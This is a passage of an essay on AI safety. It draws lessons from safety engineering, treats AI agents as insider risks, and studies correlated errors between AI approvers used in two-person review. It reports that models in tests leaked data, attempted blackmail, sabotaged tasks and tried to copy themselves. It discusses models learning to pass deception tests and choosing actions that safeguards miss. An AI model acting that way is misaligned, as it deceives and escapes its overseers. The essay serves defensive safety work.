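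The swapped-layers example is weak evidence because it shows that models tolerate accidental changes, while users who deliberately try to manipulate the same models often succeed. The argument about training is stronger. Developers can learn from ordinary experiments which methods work, because training is not an adversary trying to defeat them. But training does select for whatever scores well, and that alone can cause problems.

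Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models, 100 of which have a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 90 of the flawed ones. If the developer discards those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are flawed, or about 1 per cent. If it instead retrains the 90 until they pass, the retraining might repair half of them and only teach the other half to pass the test. In that case 55 of the 1,000 models would be flawed, a share five times as high, even though nobody was trying to deceive the developer.

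A former ExxonMobil engineer describes the same danger in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay for MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. In a refinery, an evident failure is one that operators notice during normal work, such as a large leak. A hidden failure, such as a stuck emergency valve, goes unnoticed until someone needs the valve. Training a model to pass tests for deception can turn evident failures into hidden ones.

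Pope accepts that developers would need the security mindset if a model came to act against them. His 99 per cent comparison would then no longer hold. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of harmful actions and the actions occur at random, one in 100 gets through. A model that could predict which actions the safeguards would miss might choose only those. Developers may not know when a model has reached that point, so they cannot wait for proof before they limit what it can access. During training, they can rely more on experiments, as long as they keep some tests they never train the model to pass.

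### Lessons from safety engineering

Safety engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry have long dealt with disasters that nobody intends. One of their methods, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into steps and estimates how likely each one is. Suppose the main cooling pump at a nuclear plant fails once in ten years, the backup fails to start one time in 100, and operators fail to correct the problem one time in ten. The yearly chance of all three is 1 in 10,000, if the failures are independent. If one flood could disable both pumps, the true risk would be much higher, so the engineers also have to look for common causes.

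They then compare the result with what the industry will accept. The former ExxonMobil engineer roughly estimates that a well-run refinery routinely accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. If an accident could kill many more people, companies demand several layers of protection and do not start the operation unless they can guarantee the required level of safety.

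The engineer contrasts this with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. The comparison is loose, as MIRI acknowledges, because the survey asked about the whole field and the refinery figure covers one source of risk for one year. The survey answers are also opinions, whereas refinery engineers have decades of failure records. But MIRI's demand that developers publish an estimate of the risk left after their safeguards does not depend on the survey. A developer could state its estimate and the assumptions behind it even if the range were very wide.

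#### When nobody can write the specification

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) asks whether such methods could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Byrnes spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those colleagues had to know exactly what each device should do and in what conditions. For example, a sensor had to report a certain quantity at fixed intervals, within a set margin of error.

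The engineers then built a detailed model of how the device worked, from the tolerances of its parts to its overall performance. They collected large amounts of test data to compare with the model's predictions, because a device that passed a test for reasons they did not understand might still fail in space. The probe's equipment worked on its first trip, although nobody could rehearse the full journey.

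Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, he could not have written instructions for a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI that could invent such a business would be valuable because its owners could not tell it in advance what to do. But it would have to work safely the first time it had the power to do irreversible harm. Byrnes therefore thinks high-reliability engineering is necessary but, for now, impossible. A useful specification would probably have to describe the AI's motives or disposition, and nobody knows how to write one or check that an AI meets it.

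One objection is that developers need only specify what must not happen. System-theoretic process analysis, a safety method that treats accidents as failures of control, works roughly this way. If lightning would destroy a machine, engineers list "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state it must never enter. Byrnes replies that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it followed literally, and that if developers could make it follow the spirit of the list, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

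This reply is convincing for prohibitions that depend on judgement, such as "do not mislead investors", but less so for physical limits that hardware enforces whatever the model does, such as the SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data. An engineer can specify the cap, calculate its effect and test it, much like a sensor. Such limits can restrict the damage if an AI runs a company dishonestly, but they cannot make it run the company honestly.

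Another objection is that developers already write long specifications for chatbots, with some success, and could make models extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compares relying on this to testing a car on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in freezing rain. A 99.99 per cent success rate on the track is little evidence of how the car will handle in the rain. The warning matters most for agents that work for long periods on tasks nobody has tried before. It matters less for a tool with one fixed job, such as the dosing model, because a hospital can keep the conditions of use close to those of the test.

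### AI agents as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes that the American government treat AI models in sensitive work as possible insiders. The official definitions it cites cover insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", which can include a careless clerk as well as a spy. An agency could therefore use an insider-threat programme to limit a model's access without first deciding whether the model is a faulty machine or an adversary.

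Models already have a good deal of access. Pistillo and colleagues report that the American military runs them on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has had more than 1.3 million users. In laboratory tests, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves. The memorandum acknowledges that models may not behave the same way in actual use. The intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is more relevant to ordinary practice because it affected real systems.

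Many government rules define an insider as a person, so existing programmes may not cover AI. In a June memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding further controls in case both fail. Agencies would decide in advance which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access and how to review such cases. The gap may have narrowed since then. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA has revised its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020, and that the guide now addresses AI manipulation and machine identities.

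The memorandum goes too far when it calls the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Vetting a person relies on records such as past jobs, debts and references, none of which a model has. The threat of prison may deter an employee but has no obvious equivalent for a model. In other ways, a model is easier to check and control. An employer can put it through thousands of simulated situations before giving it any access, record everything it does and withdraw its permissions at once. But thousands of agents may run on one model, so a weakness in that model can affect them all at the same time. A new version would also need fresh tests, as a new employee would need vetting.

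*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) similarly argues that some, but not all, ideas from personnel security apply to AI. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute) expects AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because they can take in more information and spot patterns in it. It also notes that security staff struggle to identify reliable warning signs even in people. Developers therefore should not expect a list of suspicious behaviours to work much better for models, and would do well to give each agent only the access its task requires.

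Threat modelling is more useful here than it was for the dosing model, because the question is what an agent could do to the systems around it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a framework for managing the risks of AI agents fourth for cost-effectiveness, and threat models of AI systems attacking their own hosts fifth.

### When both approvers are similar models

The two-person rule is weaker if similar AI models act as the approvers, because they tend to miss the same problems, just as one flood can disable two cooling pumps. Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

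Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For example, if one model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent, both will wrongly accept 0.5 per cent of false claims when their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, both will accept about 2.1 per cent, roughly four times as many.

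Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that classified each claim as true or false from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. A reviewer from another family may make different mistakes but also more of them.

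Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

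Better models can still make better approvers, even if their errors are more correlated. If two models each miss 10 per cent of bad requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about 3.3 per cent of bad requests will get past both. If each misses 2 per cent and the correlation is 0.5, about 1 per cent will. The second pair is safer, but requiring a second approval only halves the risk for that pair, compared with a cut of about two-thirds for the first.

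Adding more models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. The first five provided 90 per cent of that information, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

People also make similar mistakes to one another, but perhaps less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from separate research, and forecasting differs from approving a request to copy model weights, so the gap may not be the same size for such approvals.

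None of these studies tested models against an attacker, who would look for a request that fools both models. For the most sensitive actions, a developer should therefore count two similar models as one approver and require a person as the other. That person should decide before seeing the model's answer, or the two approvals may again depend on a single judgement.
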